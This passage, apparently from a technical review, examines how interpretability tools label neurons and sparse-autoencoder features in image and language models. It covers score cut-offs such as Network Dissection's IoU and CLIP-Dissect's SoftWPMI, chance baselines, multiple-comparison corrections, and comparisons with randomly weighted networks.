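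Concepts also overlap, although Scheirer and colleagues assume that no class lies inside another. For example, "poodle", "dog" and "animal" can all be true of the same image. If a feature fits "dog" and "puppy" equally well, softmax gives each a probability of at most 0.5 and Chow's rule refuses both, even though either would be a useful label. Scoring each concept separately, as a yes-or-no question, avoids this problem, but the tool then has to choose among several labels that pass.

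Finally, the share of released labels that are bad depends on how many features have no fitting label, which nobody knows. Suppose a rejector accepts 95% of the features that have a fitting label and 33% of those that don't, which is the average performance of the energy score on images. With 1,000 features of each sort, it would release 950 good labels and 330 bad ones, so 26% would be bad. If only 100 of 1,000 features had a fitting label, a rejector with the same acceptance rates would release 95 good labels and 297 bad ones, so 76% would be bad.

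### Refusal in vision-language models

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran a test that closely parallels feature labelling. Vision-language models such as CLIP convert an image and a list of candidate words into vectors, then choose the word whose vector is most similar to the image's. Miller and colleagues argue that the finite candidate list prevents these models from coping with unknown classes, even though their training data cover so much of the internet.

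They tested six models on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each model labelled every photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names available and once with the correct name removed. Every label in the second round was therefore wrong, just as any label is wrong for a feature that responds to an ordinary concept missing from the vocabulary. They wanted to know whether the models' scores could separate these errors from the correct labels in the first round.

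The scores separated correct labels from incorrect ones poorly. With the cut-off set to keep 95% of the correct labels, only 46% to 58% of the accepted labels were correct, depending on the model. For CLIP, using the highest softmax probability, that cut-off accepted about 69% of the errors. Stricter cut-offs didn't solve the problem, because making 95% of the accepted labels correct meant rejecting at least 88% of the correct labels.

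The raw similarity between image and word was a worse guide than softmax probability or entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the words. For CLIP, the AUROC was 0.72 for similarity and 0.80 for each of the other two. So the gap between the best score and the other scores provides information that the best score alone does not. The same may be true of features. "Ladder" scored 0.86 higher than "violin" for feature B and 0.01 higher for feature A. But a word can score well above the others and still fit badly, as the fooling images show.

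Miller and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to add random strings of letters, such as "braxl", to the list as "negative" words. The model marked an image as unknown if its best match was one of these words. The results with 2,500 negative words were as follows.

| Model | Negative words | Unknown images given a real label | Accuracy on known images | Share of accepted labels that are correct, keeping 95% of correct ones |
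|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 50,000 | 62.1% | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 2,500 | 35,092 | 57.3% | 49.8% |
| ImageBind | None | 50,000 | 76.8% | 52.8% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 | 22,872 | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | None | 50,000 | 78.5% | 54.7% |
| LanguageBind | 2,500 | 21,230 | 69.1% | 68.2% |

The words helped, but they also captured thousands of images that the models had previously labelled correctly. In some models, the words mostly removed errors that a cut-off would have caught anyway. Using random vectors instead of words had less predictable effects. With 2,500 random vectors, the SigLIP model gave a real label to only 2,258 unknown images, but its accuracy on known images fell from 75.7% to 21.1%.

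The other remedy was to lengthen the list, ideally until it named every object. Miller and colleagues added classes related to the existing ones, and found that both ordinary accuracy and the detection of unknowns got worse as the list grew. Each added word is another chance for a false match. Shorter lists aren't necessarily better for labelling features, though. In Oikarinen and Weng's test, the longer list of common words beat the shorter one, and the class names, an even shorter list, beat both. Adding the right concept helps, but any other addition may cause a false match, and someone labelling an unfamiliar feature can't tell in advance which words will help.

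### A different boundary for every model

Whether a concept counts as unknown also depends on the model that does the matching. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built OODConceptBench, a set of 30,752 images paired with phrases for less common concepts, and tested 37 vision-language models on it. They count a model as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and its phrase exceeds a cut-off calculated separately for that model.

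To find the cut-off, they took 2,000 ordinary images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of pets, and recorded each one's highest similarity to any of 553 phrases from the benchmark. They chose the 1,901st-lowest value, so about 5% of ordinary images exceed it. Because the cut-off is computed from the model's own scores, rescaling all of them doesn't change any decision. The 5% limit holds only for new images of the same kind as the 2,000.

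The resulting cut-offs ranged from 0.10 for one version of SigLIP to 0.58 for a small model trained on the DataComp dataset. A similarity of 0.25 would count as recognition in that version of SigLIP but not in the standard versions of CLIP, whose cut-offs were all close to 0.30. A labelling tool that switches matching models therefore can't keep its old cut-off.

When each model was judged by its own cut-off, the models recognized between 1.3% and 79.8% of the images. On a harder subset of 14,285 images, the best model reached 59.6%. Newer models were not reliably better, and on the full set, models released in 2025 averaged slightly below those from 2024. Some of the failures may be due to the images, because Luo and colleagues collected many of them by web search and relied on automatic filters to remove mismatches. Still, results varied widely on identical pairs, so one matching model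 can lack a concept that another has, even when the word is on both lists.

Luo and colleagues also ran a conventional test of whether one CLIP model could tell the benchmark images from a fixed set of known ones. With the same benchmark images, the AUROC was 0.83 when the known set was pet photographs and 0.40 when it was CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 everyday classes. The second result is worse than guessing, because the model tended to rate the supposedly unknown images as more familiar than the known ones. The measured success of a rejector for features could likewise change with the features chosen as known examples.

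## Cut-off scores for labelling neurons in image models

The simplest way to let a labelling tool leave a neuron unlabelled is to set a cut-off on the match score. A cut-off can provide the outside standard that the best-match rule lacks, but only if labels scoring above it fit better than those scoring below it. Researchers have applied cut-offs to neurons in image networks since 2017, and the evidence for the values they chose varies a good deal.

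### How Network Dissection scores a label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had a cut-off from the start. Its 1,197 annotated concepts come from five existing image collections, which the paper merged into one called Broden, excluding concepts with fewer than ten example images. The number of examples is very uneven, with an average of 59,250 per colour and 38 per scene. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

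The method scores a neuron by how well its activations outline each concept:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above that level. This area is the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the area that shows the concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
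5. Take the concept with the highest IoU, and accept it as the neuron's label if the IoU is above 0.04.

The formula for the last two steps is

IoU = area in both the mask and the concept ÷ area in at least one of them

An IoU of 0 means that the two areas never overlap, and an IoU of 1 means that they are identical. The method adds up the areas over all images annotated for that type of concept before dividing, so the score doesn't depend only on the images that activate the neuron most. It can therefore reveal that a label fits less well than those images suggest. For example, Zhou and colleagues mixed the neurons of one layer at random and searched the mixtures for a head detector. The top images of the best mixture looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection showed that it was less consistent than it looked.

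The 0.5% activation level is also a cut-off, and changing it can change which label scores highest. Zhou and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a much looser level, the best label for both was "brown". With a level stricter than 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects.

### What an IoU of 0.04 allows

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that we count whole images instead of areas. A neuron fires on 200 images, the word "ladder" applies to 400, and 40 images belong to both groups. The number of images in at least one group is 200 + 400 − 40 = 560, so

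IoU = 40 ÷ 560 = 0.07

The label "ladder" passes, although only a fifth of the images that activate the neuron show a ladder, and 360 of the 400 ladder images do not activate it. The label would still pass if only 24 images both showed a ladder and activated the neuron, because 24 ÷ 576 is just over 0.04. Then 88% of the images that activate the neuron would show no ladder.

IoU values tend to look worse than the matches they describe. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas and half of each lies inside the other, the IoU is only 0.33. But 0.04 is low even on this scale, because it means that less than 8% of each of two equal areas lies inside the other.

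The highest possible IoU also differs between concepts, because the mask always covers about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers a larger share c, the IoU can't exceed 0.005 ÷ c, even when every pixel in the mask belongs to the concept. For a concept that covers 1% of the area, the limit is 0.5. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the area and has a limit of about 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can't pass the cut-off. Colour detectors therefore need a much closer match to pass than detectors of many ordinary objects do.

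### Which labels the cut-off removes

Bau and colleagues mainly report the number of distinct concepts that pass the cut-off in a layer, so ten neurons that detect dogs count once. ResNet-152, the deepest network they tested, had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG had the most distinct concepts relative to the number of neurons in the layer.

These rankings don't show how many neurons end up with an acceptable label. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that only a small fraction of the neurons pass even in ResNet, and that only about a quarter of the Broden concepts match any neuron. He also finds the cut-off "surprisingly low" and notes that the best examples shown reach an IoU of only 0.30. The arithmetic above supports his view of the cut-off. The 0.30 score is a weaker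 objection, because two regions of equal size with that score share almost half their area.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) counts the distinct concepts that Network Dissection assigns with and without the cut-off. It examines two layers in each of two versions of VGG16, one from the TorchVision software library and one from the Network Dissection project.

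| Network | Layer | Concepts without the cut-off | Concepts with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchVision version | Conv4_3 (earlier) | 114 | 51 | 55% |
| TorchVision version | Conv5_3 (last) | 144 | 96 | 33% |
| Network Dissection version | Conv4_3 (earlier) | 118 | 47 | 60% |
| Network Dissection version | Conv5_3 (last) | 144 | 102 | 29% |

So even a low cut-off makes a large difference, especially in the earlier layer. In the TorchVision version of that layer, it removed 25 of 35 object concepts but only 9 of 31 textures. Only one colour remained in each of the four cases, as we would expect if the limit on IoU makes it hard for colours to pass. The table probably understates the number of neurons affected, because a concept disappears only when every neuron with that label falls below the cut-off.

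Chormai and colleagues then dropped the cut-off for their main experiments, where they used the labels to group a layer's neurons for comparison with their own method. Every neuron therefore got a concept, including neurons whose best match Bau and colleagues would have rejected.

A rejected neuron may still detect something ordinary that Broden has no label for. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of "the corner of a room", which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool. A neuron that detects only these legs would overlap with a small part of the area labelled "chair", so it might score below the cut-off.

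Human ratings suggest that this happens often in early layers. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. In its first layer, raters accepted a human-written description for 57 of the 96 neurons. For those 57, a second group of raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of Network Dissection's labels. Bau and colleagues attribute the difference to Broden, whose colours and textures described only a minority of these neurons well. In the last convolutional layer, where neurons tend to detect objects, the figures were 91% and 71%.

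Freiesleben raises a separate objection that no IoU cut-off can meet. He argues that a neuron represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the neuron changes how the network handles the concept. IoU tests only the first condition. He cites follow-up work in which removing neurons reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Up to 37 neurons in ResNet match "airplane", and he expects removing all of them to do only minor damage. However, redundancy could explain some of the small effects. If 37 neurons contain the same information, the network can lose several without much harm, even if it relies on the group.

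### CLIP-Dissect's score and its cut-off

CLIP-Dissect works without annotated areas, so it needs a different match score. Oikarinen and Weng compared four scores on the output neurons of a network trained on ImageNet. Cosine similarity between a neuron's activations and CLIP's ratings of how well a word fits each image gave the right name for only 15.9% of the neurons, probably because images that barely activate the neuron had too much influence. The best score, SoftWPMI, gave the right name for 95%.

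SoftWPMI is a softened form of weighted pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things go together than their separate frequencies would suggest. The method computes it in four steps:

1. For every probe image x and every word t, use CLIP to estimate p(t|x), the probability that t is the right word for x out of the whole list.
2. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and give each a weight w. The weight falls evenly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and stands for the probability that the image shows what the neuron detects.
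3. For each word, multiply together the values of 1 − w + w × p(t|x) for the 100 images. Call the product F(t).
4. Divide F(t) by its average over all neurons in the layer, and take the logarithm.

The weights stop one odd image from ruling out a good word. If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0 for the top image, F(t) shrinks by a factor of 500 but does not become 0. Dividing by the layer's average penalises words that suit almost any picture.

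A score of 0 means that the word fits this neuron's top images as well as it fits those of the layer's neurons on average. The score therefore measures how distinctive the word is for the neuron within its layer, and a distinctive word can still describe the images badly. Oikarinen and Weng accept labels that score above 0.16, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.17.

Oikarinen and Weng chose the cut-off of 0.16 using human judgements. Two evaluators looked at the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks, and the ten images that activated each neuron most. A label scored 1 if it matched most of the images, 0.5 if it matched about half or was too general, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then took the lowest cut-off at which the accepted labels averaged at least 0.75.

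With this cut-off, 69.7% of the neurons kept their label in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and 77.8% did in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that around 20% to 30% of neurons have no simple explanation. Their ratings don't support such a strong conclusion, because the labels below the cut-off still averaged 0.53. Many of the rejected neurons had a label that was at least partly right. Others may have had a fitting word that the method missed.

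The ratings are also a fairly weak standard. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons, although one said yes and the other no for only 2.4%. In a later crowdsourced study, raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5. Words picked at random from the list still averaged 2.61, so people looking at ten pictures can apparently find some sense in a meaningless label.

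The score and the ratings also cover only the strongest activations. The score is based on 100 images, less than 0.1% of the usual probe set for these neurons, which has over 100,000. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking for some of the most interpretable neurons. Labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and top 5% began to show quite different things. A neuron can therefore pass the cut-off with a label that fits only a small part of what activates it.

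### A separate cut-off for each layer

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to study how concepts change from layer to layer in vision transformers, a type of image network. The researchers kept a neuron's label only if its score was above the mean score of its layer. They decided against a fixed cut-off of 0.16 because the score depends on the word list and the probe images.

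| Network | Average cut-off | Neurons that kept a label |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.17 | 317 of 768 per layer (41%) |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 323 of 768 per layer (42%) |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 309 of 768 per layer (40%) |
| MAE | 0.17 | 331 of 768 per layer (43%) |
| ResNet50 | 0.21 | From 32 of 64 in the first layer studied to 893 of 2,048 in the last |

The shares are similar because the rule almost forces them to be. If three neurons have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88, the mean is 0.91, and the rule rejects two good labels. If the scores are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, the mean is 0.037, and the rule accepts two bad ones. Like the best-match rule, a layer mean uses no outside standard. It compares neurons only with one another, so it will accept some labels in a layer of pure noise and reject some in a layer where every label is right.

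This matters for the study's finding that early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts and later layers had about twice as many. Dorszewski and colleagues argue that less reliable labels can't explain the difference, because every layer kept about the same number of labels. But a cut-off at the mean would produce similar numbers of labels even if those in the early layers were much worse. The labels themselves are better evidence, because several neurons in an early layer often share a plausible one. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the supervised transformer have the label "green".

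Not all of the labels that passed the cut-off are convincing. Across the models, 1,450 of the 20,000 words passed, and Dorszewski and colleagues sorted them into categories. Most are colours, objects, places and so on, but 34 were categorised as "unknown", including "aaa" and "slashdot". Another 127 are abstract words, such as "itinerary" and "habit". Some of these may reflect a real pattern in the images, but an above-average score is not enough to show that.

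### Testing a label on fresh images

The cut-offs so far apply to the same images that produced the label. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) instead treat each label as a hypothesis and test it on new images. They examined a layer of 64 neurons in a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways.

Three methods proposed labels. CLIP-Dissect chose from its usual 20,000 words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in images that did and did not activate the neuron, and named what distinguished the first group. Concept Induction used logical reasoning to search a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for one that covered the activating images and excluded the others.

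For each label, Dalal and colleagues collected around 200 pictures from Google Images. They used 80% of the pictures for the main test and held back the rest. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the main-test pictures activated the neuron. For neuron 1, Concept Induction produced the label "cross_walk", and 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (88.7%) activated the neuron, so the label was confirmed.

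| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label (of 64) | Distinct confirmed labels | Neurons that also passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The rule ignores how often a neuron fires on other images, so a neuron that fires on everything would pass with any label. Neuron 1 also fired on 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels, so "cross_walk" is a much poorer description than one would expect from the 88.7%. If 1% of images showed a crosswalk and the neuron fired on 28.9% of the rest, only 3% of the images that activate it would show a crosswalk. Such a label would have a low IoU, because false alarms lower IoU as well as misses.

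The statistical test in the last column partly makes up for this. It uses the pictures that Dalal and colleagues held back to check whether those showing the labelled concept tend to produce higher activations than the others. "Building" passed the 80% rule for neuron 0 but failed this test. Passing the test shows that the neuron responds more strongly to the concept than to other things, though not necessarily by much.

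A good label can fail when tested on new images because the search engine returned unsuitable ones. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. One showed mostly sky, with a road sign as the only hint of a crosswalk. The test also can't be used for a concept that nobody can express as a search query.

CLIP-Dissect had no confirmed label for 56 of the 64 neurons, but GPT-4 gave at least 17 of those 56 a label that passed both tests. For those neurons, at least, the refusal was due to CLIP-Dissect and its word list. Someone using only CLIP-Dissect might have concluded that most of the layer was uninterpretable.

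### SemanticLens and the empty prompt

Another problem with a cut-off on raw similarity is that some similarity has nothing to do with the concept. Tools usually put a candidate word into a standard phrase, such as "a photo of a ladder", before CLIP turns it into a vector. Part of the similarity to an image may come from the standard wording rather than the candidate word.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, correct for this. SemanticLens takes the images that activate a neuron most, crops them to the part that matters to the neuron, and uses a model such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the neuron. In tests on ImageNet, 30 images were enough for the average to settle. The score for a word is then

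score = similarity(neuron, phrase with the word) − similarity(neuron, phrase without a word)

If no word on the list scores above a threshold, the neuron gets no label.

Suppose "ladder" has a similarity of 0.27 to each of two neurons, and the empty phrase has a similarity of 0.26 to one and 0.18 to the other. A cut-off on raw similarity would accept both labels or reject both. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity gives scores of 0.01 and 0.09, so a cut-off of 0.05 would reject the first label and accept the second. The subtraction lowers every word's score for a given neuron by the same amount, so it doesn't change which word ranks first. It affects only whether that word is accepted, by comparing it with the empty phrase, which is a standard from outside the list.

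SemanticLens can also audit a model against two lists of concepts supplied by the user. The valid list contains what the model should rely on, and the spurious list contains things that only tend to accompany the right answer in the training data. SemanticLens scores every neuron against both lists and takes the best match in each. Neurons that match neither list count as "unexpected". Dreyer and colleagues point out that earlier audits search only for concepts the user already has in mind, which leaves the rest of the model unexamined. SemanticLens instead lists the unmatched neurons for investigation, each with the training images that activate it and its effect on the model's decisions.

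Dreyer and colleagues report that SemanticLens detected components tied to spurious correlations and linked them to the training data involved. They also used it to check a model that identifies melanoma against the ABCDE rule, doctors' checklist for suspicious moles (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution).

However, whether a neuron counts as "unexpected" depends on the two lists. A neuron that responds to rulers is unexpected if the user forgot to write "ruler", so many unexpected neurons will simply respond to a concept the user left out. Mixtures may also count as unexpected. If a neuron responds to both ladders and violins, its average vector lies between the two and may be close to neither word.

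### How researchers chose the cut-offs

Bau and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.04 in particular. They defend it by noting that other values change how many neurons pass but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That defence is reasonable for a study that compares networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a given neuron detects ladders, because the answer can change with the cut-off.

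One of their experiments shows that neurons don't pass the cut-off automatically. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and applied a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, but the number of distinct concepts matched above the cut-off fell by 80%. The remaining fifth is hard to interpret because some of those matches could be accidents that a higher cut-off would remove, and a random mixture may also respond to a real concept.

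Dalal and colleagues call their 80% figure "somewhat arbitrary". Dorszewski and colleagues used the layer mean because they wanted similar numbers of labels in every model, which is unrelated to whether the labels are correct. Of these numbers, only Oikarinen and Weng's 0.16 comes from judgements of actual labels, but they chose the target of 0.75 themselves, and the resulting cut-off may not suit another word list or probe set.

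None of these studies sets its cut-off by weighing the harm of a wrong label against the harm of a refusal, as Chow's rule requires. A fixed IoU cut-off also doesn't account for how much overlap would occur by chance. In the ladder example, the neuron fired on 200 images, the word applied to 400, and they shared 40. In a probe set of 100,000 images, we would expect an unrelated word of the same frequency to share about one image with the neuron, so 40 is strong evidence of a connection. In a probe set of 2,000, we would expect 40 by chance alone. The label passes in both cases because the IoU is 0.07 in both. Some later methods, such as INVERT, therefore test a match against chance.

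## Chance baselines for a match

To decide whether a match beats chance, we need to know what scores unrelated features and labels would get. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, built such a comparison into INVERT, a labelling method for image networks. INVERT needs images with concept labels, but not the outlines that an IoU cut-off requires. It pairs every image that shows a concept with every image that doesn't, and counts how often the first activates the neuron more strongly:

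AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation ÷ all pairs

The AUROC used in open-set recognition can also measure how well a neuron matches a concept. It is the probability that the neuron activates more strongly on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it, which is about 0.5 for an unrelated neuron. AUROC is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test statistic, so that test can be used to find the p-value, the probability that an unrelated neuron would do at least as well by luck.

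Suppose three ladder images produce activations of 9, 6 and 2, and three other images produce 5, 3 and 1. The ladder image has the higher activation in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. If the neuron had nothing to do with ladders, all 20 ways of assigning three of the six ranks to the ladder images would be equally likely. Four of them give an AUC at least this high, so the p-value is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. Even a perfect AUC would have a p-value of 0.05 here, so a good label can fail because the probe set has too few examples.

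Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 images, with 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories. With this many images, an AUC of about 0.58 for a single class gives a p-value of 0.05. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

### The cost of choosing the best of many words

The Mann-Whitney p-value is valid for a label that someone chose before seeing the activations. The best-match rule gives chance many more opportunities.

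Suppose a feature is tested against 1,000 independent words, and a match is accepted if its p-value is below 0.001. An unrelated feature has a 0.999 probability of failing the test for any one word, so the probability that it fails for all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. About 63% of unrelated features would therefore match at least one word by chance and receive a label. With the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect uses by default, each unrelated feature would get about 20 false matches on average.

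INVERT has the same problem. Bykov and colleagues describe the test for a single given concept and use a significance level of 0.05. At that level, about 37 of the 1,473 classes and categories would pass the test with an AUC above 0.5 even if the neuron were unrelated to all of them. INVERT can also combine concepts, as in "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup", which multiplies the number of candidates.

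One solution is to choose each feature's label on one set of images and test it on another, as Dalal and colleagues did with pictures from Google. Each feature then has only one label to test. Without a second set, the test has to account for the search for the best label.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 words and an overall level of 0.05, each word's p-value must be at most 0.00005. The probability of any false match is then at most 5%, even if the words are related. However, weaker but real matches fail this stricter test, as we can see by calculating the AUC that a class with 50 of the 50,000 images would need to pass.

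| Search | Required p-value | Required AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One label, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 labels for one feature | 0.00005 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 labels for each of 500 features | 0.0000001 | 0.72 |

Someone labelling thousands of features may accept a few false labels to get more true ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted matches that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m tests and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q × k ÷ m, where q is the chosen rate. It then accepts the matches with the k smallest p-values.

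Suppose we test one label for each of 1,000 features, and 200 of the p-values are below 0.02. If every label were wrong, we would expect about 20 p-values that low. At most about 10% of the 200 matches should therefore be false, so the procedure accepts them at q = 0.1. Bonferroni would accept only matches with p-values below 0.00005.

### Surprisal and selectivity

A neuron can match one concept significantly because it responds to many. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) therefore tests two properties together. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as a person's grandmother.

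They start with the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Let p be the share of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as this neuron's. Then

surprisal = −log p

selectivity = surprisal for this concept ÷ sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts

If no neuron has a special connection to any concept, the p-value for surprisal is p itself, and the p-value for a selectivity of s with a list of C concepts is (1 − s)^(C − 1). Knauer and Rodner take the smaller p-value and multiply it by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons. This is a Bonferroni correction for two tests on every pair of neuron and concept.

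With 2,304 neurons and 20 concepts, a selectivity of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.001 before correction, but the correction multiplies this by 92,160, which takes it far above 1. A selectivity of 0.6 still has a p-value of about 0.003 after correction.

They applied the tests to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using emergency-department records and diagnostic codes as the concepts. They reported the best neuron-concept pair for each of four prediction tasks.

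| Prediction task | Best concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last pair had the highest possible surprisal and still failed, because no surprisal value can pass this test. The smallest possible p is 1 ÷ N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result. Surprisal also ranks neurons only against one another, so some neuron comes first for every concept, even in a network of pure noise.

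Selectivity has a different weakness, because it covers only the concepts on the list. A neuron that responds mainly to something not on the list can look selective for the most closely related listed concept.

The formulas also assume that scores are independent across neurons and across concepts, which is unlikely when one diagnostic code is a subtype of another. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) replaces the formulas with a permutation test. It uses mutual information directly instead of ranking it, and shuffles diagnoses among patients while keeping each patient's set of codes together. This breaks any link between activations and diagnoses but preserves the relations among the codes.

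They used the maximum statistic to correct for the search. After each shuffle, the test records the highest score anywhere in the search, and a real score is significant only if it beats nearly all of these maxima. This gives a best-match rule the right baseline, which is the best match that the same search would find by luck. If many words on a list are near-synonyms, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the maxima are lower and the test is less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

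Under 1% of TabPFN's neurons were both significantly related to a concept and selective for it. The best neuron-concept pairs now involved concepts such as heart failure and depressive episodes instead of congenital malformations or transport accidents. The new test may not be the reason for this change, because the researchers had also moved to a newer version of TabPFN and excluded rare codes.

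### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling labels shows whether a feature is related to a concept, but not whether the network learned that relation. Even a network with random weights can preserve some of the structure in its inputs. A second kind of baseline therefore applies the whole labelling method to an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

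- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

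Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

Examples from the random networks help to explain the high scores. One latent in the untrained model fired on "papers", whether these were academic papers, identity documents or sandpaper. Another, in a network with random weights and trained embeddings, fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for it, and a language model can often describe that latent correctly even though it only detects a particular token.

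Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas latents in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description.

The result shows that a high average score is not enough to prove that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model. The researchers stress that it does not mean SAEs fail to find them. They tested only Pythia models, and they cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models of chess games in which trained and random models did differ. Chess may differ because useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the way most words are.

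In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model given descriptions of this SAE's latents predicted with 88% accuracy whether a text activated a latent, compared with 90% for a normal SAE.

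This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component, and the encoder was free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, the share of latents scoring above 70% dropped clearly, to about 30%. Many random detectors therefore still looked interpretable.

Korznikov and colleagues' results also show the risk of searching in the other direction, from a concept to the feature that best matches it. In one comparison, the single best latent for a concept predicted it with 70% accuracy, both in a normal SAE and in one whose decoder was frozen at random values. They point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

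### A hypothesis test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a standard test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for how many it tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

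The paper reproduces this kind of error in a BERT language model with random weights. Uncorrected tests on 300 film-review sentences found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these results, but it would not remove an effect that is real and also present in a random network. For that, the paper proposes the following test:

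1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record a score, T.
2. Create B random versions of the network and apply the same method to each.
3. Count how many of the random versions score at least T.
4. Compute p = (1 + count) ÷ (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is (3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using fewer raises the lowest possible p, which is 0.048 with 20 networks.

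The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a layer's activations. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at every layer they were not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the tokens themselves. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places worked fairly well on the embeddings alone, and only probes on the final layers clearly beat those on networks with random layers on top of the same embeddings.

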